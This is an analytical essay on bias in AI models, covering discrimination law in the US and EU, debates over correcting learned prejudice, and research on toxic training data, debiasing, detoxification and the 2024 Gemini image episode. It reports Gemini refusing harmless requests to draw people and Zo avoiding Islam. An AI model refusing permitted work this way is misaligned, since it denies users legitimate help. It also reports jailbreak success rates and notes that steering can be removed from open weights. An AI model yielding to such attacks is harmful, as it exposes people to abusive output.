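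The Justice Department has gone further and declared liability for disparate impact alone unconstitutional. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) explains that the department would accept unequal results at most as evidence of intent, because it believes employers who fear liability for them will start to consider race when they hire. The worry has some basis, since an employer whose model fails the four-fifths rule could pass it by favouring the group that did badly, which would be direct discrimination. But the employer could also look for a better label or drop an irrelevant input, as the makers of the hospital software did. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to rescind the 1978 selection standards that contain the rule, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports.

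None of this repeals the employment statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can continue. But they must do so without the agency's investigators, which is especially difficult in cases about software. Proof of intent will seldom exist for a model that picked up its preferences from text, so if disparate impact disappeared, much discrimination by machines would have no remedy in American federal law.

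Indirect discrimination remains unlawful in the EU. Directives from 2000 and 2006 prohibit it in employment on grounds of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The AI Act of 2024 also classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

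European job applicants still have trouble getting evidence of discrimination. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company that rejected her without an interview and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, though a national court could count a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. An applicant who suspects that a model's scores are discriminatory has the same difficulty, and would need to know how it scored thousands of other people.

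## What a model should keep of what society says

Discrimination law limits what a company may do with a model's judgements, but it provides much less guidance on what the model should learn, how it should portray people by default, or which opinions it should repeat. Developers settle those questions whenever they choose a corpus, a filter or a group of raters. There are three main views on how they should do so.

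On the *descriptive* view, a model should describe society as it is, including the unflattering parts. On the *corrective* view, developers should change what the model has absorbed until it treats groups equally. On the *pluralist* view, a model should represent the range of reasonable opinion.

Suppose someone asks a model for a story about a doctor. A strict descriptivist wants the model to make the doctor a woman as often as real doctors are women. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, state the corrective standard for a similar case. If a sentence mentions a doctor's research and gives no other clue to the doctor's gender, a perfectly debiased model should prefer "his" and "her" equally. A pluralist has no distinct position on the pronoun, but would care what the model wrote if the user asked whether doctors should help patients to die.

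### The argument against correction

The simplest argument for the descriptive view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Accuracy is neutral.
2. Correction imposes somebody's values.
3. So developers should not correct what a model has learned from society.

The most powerful supporter of keeping what a model learns from society is the US government, which in July 2025 ordered its agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral language models. Some researchers hold a milder version of this view. In the early draft of their study of word vectors, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan were sceptical about editing the vectors, because this would also damage a program's knowledge of the world. They preferred to keep the knowledge and apply rules about fair behaviour when the program acts. This makes practical sense, because a model that has never learned a slur can't help to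 moderate a forum, and one that hasn't learned that most nurses are women will be little use to a union studying nurses' pay.

The first premise is true of a single statistic, which is the same whoever looks it up. But a model that writes about doctors could match any of several figures. In the United States, women are roughly four in ten practising doctors and more than half of medical students, and their share of the doctors mentioned in a web corpus differs from both. An uncorrected model will be closest to the corpus, which the audits described earlier showed to be a poor measure of society. Someone who wants an accurate description should therefore favour some correction towards the statistics. Choosing which accurate facts to show isn't neutral either, as Google's answer about an Algerian made clear.

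The second premise is also true, but it doesn't favour leaving a model alone. Engineers have already chosen to keep text that resembles Wikipedia, and companies have already chosen whose ratings to reward. An uncorrected model is a base model, not a chatbot, and it may continue a question about Algerians as a bigot would. The premise does support a smaller demand, that developers publish their choices so that other people can dispute them.

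Even if both premises were completely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a fact about a group doesn't settle how to treat one of its members, as the EU ruling on insurance premiums shows. The value behind that ruling came from treaties and legislation, so it has a better claim to be imposed than an engineer's private opinion. The argument is strongest for plain questions of fact, where a false answer helps nobody.

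### The argument for correction

Bolukbasi and colleagues give an example of how an association left in word vectors can affect a search. Someone searches a university's website for a computer science doctoral student, and two students have pages that differ only in the names Mary and John. A search engine that uses the vectors may rank John's page higher because computing terms are closer to male names. This makes Mary harder to find without improving the results, since the person searching didn't ask about the sex ratio in computing.

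The philosophers Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) argue in *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?* that algorithms need education and not just training. They think developers can eventually fix data that leave people out. But even perfectly representative data would record an unjust society, and they ask how a system that had learned only from such data could ever act justly. They call this the hard problem. When adults educate children, they keep some accurate material away from them, such as war documentaries, because children may copy what they see. They also choose books, set examples and correct mistakes.

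The comparison is useful but has weak points. A large corpus also contains the writings of people who fought the status quo. Parents eventually let their children watch the documentary, because an adult who has never heard of war or racism is badly prepared for life, and most chatbot users are adults. The analogy therefore supports teaching a model how to respond to prejudice more than it supports shielding the model from it. It also doesn't settle who should do the teaching, and a company whose model talks to hundreds of millions of people has far more influence than any parent.

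Equal treatment needs a definition too. In decisions it is fairly clear, because two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same score. It is less clear in stories and pictures, where it could mean that half of all doctors are women, that half of all characters are women, or that each character's sex is left to chance. Adding women to every kind of job doesn't solve the problem, since it made OLMo's texts about care work more stereotyped.

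### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Neither view helps much with questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether the state should pay for religious schools. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, and most later work uses this framework.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in politics for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window is

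W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and the model's response should cover all of it. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies, for example as a Catholic or a secular liberal would. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population does:

P(model answers y to x) = share of the population that answers y to x

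If 60% of a country's people oppose paying for religious schools, the model opposes it in 60% of its replies.

These suit different users. An undecided voter would want the whole window, a priest drafting a sermon would want steering, and a pollster testing a questionnaire would want the distribution. The distributional kind applies the descriptive view to opinions and has the same weakness. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, such a model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Somebody also has to pick the population, and it isn't obvious whose opinions a chatbot with users in every country should match. Steering risks replacing a group's views with a caricature, as Durmus and colleagues had already observed.

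Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that ordinary post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. Post-training fits a model to an average preference, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise. It may have a milder effect on Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites the suggestion that longer chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives.

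Later researchers have mostly worked on methods. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, combined a general model with smaller models of particular communities and needed another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined steering, comparing how closely models followed an organisation's own way of reaching decisions with how often they reached the right decision. In one of the fields it studied, models that differed greatly on the first measure scored about the same on the second. A test that checks only the answers could therefore pass a model that applies somebody else's values.

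### Who decides which views are unreasonable

For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Rawls's test is whether people who hold a view offer others fair terms as equals. The two tests give different results when a prejudice is popular. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, more than four in five Italians had an unfavourable opinion of Roma. The view that landlords should be free to turn Roma away might well have enough support in Italy to count as reasonable by Sorensen's definition, but it plainly fails Rawls's test.

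The framework allows extra restrictions from above, for example for safety. It also separates reasonable answers from correct ones. Correct answers are those that someone can verify conclusively or that nearly everyone accepts, so a model needn't offer Holocaust denial as one perspective among several. But if developers draw the window of reasonable answers badly, they create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models are poor at this.

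Whether a model keeps society's prejudices depends almost entirely on the restrictions, and each candidate for setting them has a drawback. A poll lets a majority vote on the standing of a minority. Expert panels are slow, and their members may share one social background. Companies, which voters cannot remove, currently set most of the restrictions through their instructions to raters and their written principles. An elected government has a mandate, but its successor may define ideology differently. Setting restrictions is easier if the task is narrow, because deciding whether a view denies some people equal standing takes less judgement than deciding whether it is right. Courts already decide similar questions in discrimination cases. A model can also explain an unreasonable view without recommending it, as a history teacher does with segregation.

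### Keeping some toxic text

A model can explain or detect a prejudice only if it has learned something about it, so it matters whether that knowledge can be kept from affecting the model's other output. Developers have usually tried to filter hateful text out of the corpus. The audits found that this also removes minority writing, and it may make a model worse at recognising hate and harder to correct.

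Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, adding text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a difference between models couldn't come from a loss of clean data. They trained each mixture twice.

The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 20%, but they also became better at recognising it. Li and colleagues then tried several corrections, including *steering*, which finds the directions in a model's internal states that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the states away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from a collection about 13 demographic groups.

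| Correction | Trained on C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Whichever correction was used, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65, and the model was still less toxic than the clean model under medium steering, which scored 28.3 for toxicity at a loss of 2.72.

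The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to store than it has separate directions to store them in, so concepts have to share. Li and colleagues call this *entanglement* and measure it for a concept i as

E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where v is the direction, of length 1, that represents a concept. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with that of, say, frank medical writing, and pushing the model away from one will harm the other. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

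More hate isn't always better, since toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that. The best share for a large model is unknown. Toxicity also differs from prejudice. An automatic toxicity detector might give a low score to a courteous essay on race science and a high score to a friendly tweet in African American English. Li and colleagues didn't test whether steering harmed the dialect.

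The knowledge stays harmless only while the steering is on. When the researchers attacked the models with prompts designed to break their restraints, strong steering cut the success rate from 82% to 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan data, and from 80% to 46% for the model trained without it. Anyone who can download the model with 4chan data can switch the steering off, and would then have the more toxic of the two. The method therefore suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the parameters.

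Another option is to keep the text and label it. Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed placing a note before each toxic or harmless passage in the corpus to mark it as such, and prompting the finished model with the harmless note. Pretraining normally provides no such sign that one passage is toxic and another on the same subject is harmless. In Li's comparison, the method lowered toxicity to 19.0 on the prompts about demographic groups, but on a second set of prompts the score was 30.1, only slightly below the uncorrected model's 31.2.

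### Editing word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from vectors after training. They first found a gender direction g, using the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". From every word that isn't gendered by definition, they then subtracted the part that lies along that direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

and rescaled the result to its original length. "Queen" and "father" kept their gender. A further step made the neutral words equally close to both members of each chosen pair, so that "nurse" was no nearer to "she" than to "he". By the researchers' own measure the bias had gone, and the vectors still solved ordinary analogies.

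Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias remained in the edited word vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort the edited vectors into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before editing and about 50% by chance. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. They also tested a method that gathers gender into a single coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate. With that method, the clusters matched the original lean 85.6% of the time, and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

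Removing the gender component from word vectors barely changes how similar two words are. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a gender component of 0.2. Removing that component lowers their dot product to 0.56, and rescaling the vectors brings the similarity to 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer linked to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program that screens résumés could learn from such neighbours to prefer men.

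Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered is not prejudice. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the words "nurse" and "caregiver" would be close together even if half the people in those jobs were men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry". But whatever the origin of the remaining pattern, a program can use it to sort people by sex. The same is true of the associations that remain in language models after post-training.

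### Correction in later training

Gandhi and colleagues propose a remedy for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They argue that this stage often amplifies bias because it minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group of examples and still score well. Their method belongs to a family that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

choose θ to minimise the largest value of L(θ, g) over all groups g

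where L(θ, g) is the average loss on group g. They report a significant reduction in bias with little loss of performance, and their version finds the groups without a list of sensitive words.

The experiments used BERT and its relatives, older models that fill gaps in sentences and don't hold conversations. In the simpler versions, a group is a set of similar sentences, such as those with religious terms. A model could predict religious sentences as well as any others and still write worse things about Muslims than about Christians, so the bias tests have to show whether equal prediction loss leads to equal treatment.

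Detoxification, which discourages a finished model from writing abuse, can also do harm. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to the language model GPT-2, and all four reduced toxicity. One continued the model's training on harmless comments, two used a second program to push its word choices away from toxicity, and one generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

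Three of these detoxification methods also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, especially text by or about minorities. With one method, perplexity doubled on harmless tweets in the English more typical of white Americans and rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words like "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on matching tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers who compared continuations of 100 tweets judged that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when the tweet was in African American English.

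Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. All the methods learned what is toxic from comments that people had rated, and Sap and colleagues had shown that raters label the dialect toxic too readily. Comments that mention minorities also contain more abuse, because minorities receive more of it, so a model that learns to avoid abuse may also avoid mentioning minorities. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for instance, would discuss Christianity but not Islam. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the measured size of the effect is out of date, but a company that still relies on such ratings has the same problem.

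### The image generator of 2024

The best-known failure of bias correction happened in February 2024, soon after Google let its Gemini chatbot draw people. Users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 got pictures that included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Others got popes and American Founding Fathers of various races, and some found that the chatbot refused requests to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February and brought the feature back with a new model that August, at first for paying users.

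Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons in a blog post. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google was trying to solve a real problem. An uncorrected generator may draw nearly all engineers as men, and users around the world may reasonably want to see people like themselves. No fact determines the right picture for a request like "engineer", but history does for a German soldier in 1943. The correction seems to have been a general rule that took too little account of the user's request, much like the 2026 safety flag that reacted to the word "alone".

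The case shows that a crude correction can falsify reality, though critics often cite it as proof that correction in general does. People who favor correction have no reason to want pictures of Black soldiers in Hitler's army, since these misrepresent a regime that persecuted Black people. A correction that depends on the request would satisfy both sides here, but they would still disagree about the engineer.

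Instructions in the prompt are the cheapest correction and among the weakest, as the StereoTales experiment showed.

### European rules on training data

The EU's AI Act regulates the data behind high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text, which requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties can conflict. A representative record of an industry's past hiring includes its discrimination, so a provider who meets the requirement for representative data may have more bias to correct.

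None of this binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk rules, a delay that the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to recruitment software and other stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards providers were supposed to follow. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

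The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know people's ethnicity, but European data protection law generally forbids it to process that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a replaces it with a broader exception that also covers companies that use such systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

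To use the exception, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also control access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the storage period has ended. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 to keep the exception limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that limit. Another condition bars other parties from accessing the data, which protects privacy but may prevent outside researchers from repeating the check.

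As of December 2026, a company may therefore use sensitive data to look for bias, but Article 10 doesn't yet require it to look. The new article expressly creates no such duty for systems outside the high-risk category, which will normally include a chatbot that writes stories about Jewish bankers.

### The American order on neutrality

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) summarises its two "Unbiased AI Principles": language models bought by the federal government should be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology, and its preamble cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into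 a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to federal purchases, not to what companies offer the public. A supplier that breaks its terms and doesn't fix the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

Agencies have been carrying it out since 11 December 2025, when the president's budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). These instructions require agencies to put the principles into every new request for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) followed in May. GovWin's *The Latest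 Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the government's central purchasing agency postponed a separate standard clause, on data rights and safeguards in AI contracts, after companies asked for more time, and then left it out of the changes announced for June 2026.

The order's demand for truth is easy to defend, but its idea of neutrality has the same flaw as the argument against correction, because a developer who leaves a stereotype in place has also made a choice. The order targets judgements that developers add on purpose. It doesn't forbid a company to test whether its model scores identical résumés equally, so the same recruitment model could meet both the American and the European rules. The two governments differ more in their concerns. The order addresses what a model writes, including the sex and race of the people it depicts, whereas Article 10 is mainly about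 systems that affect people's safety and rights.
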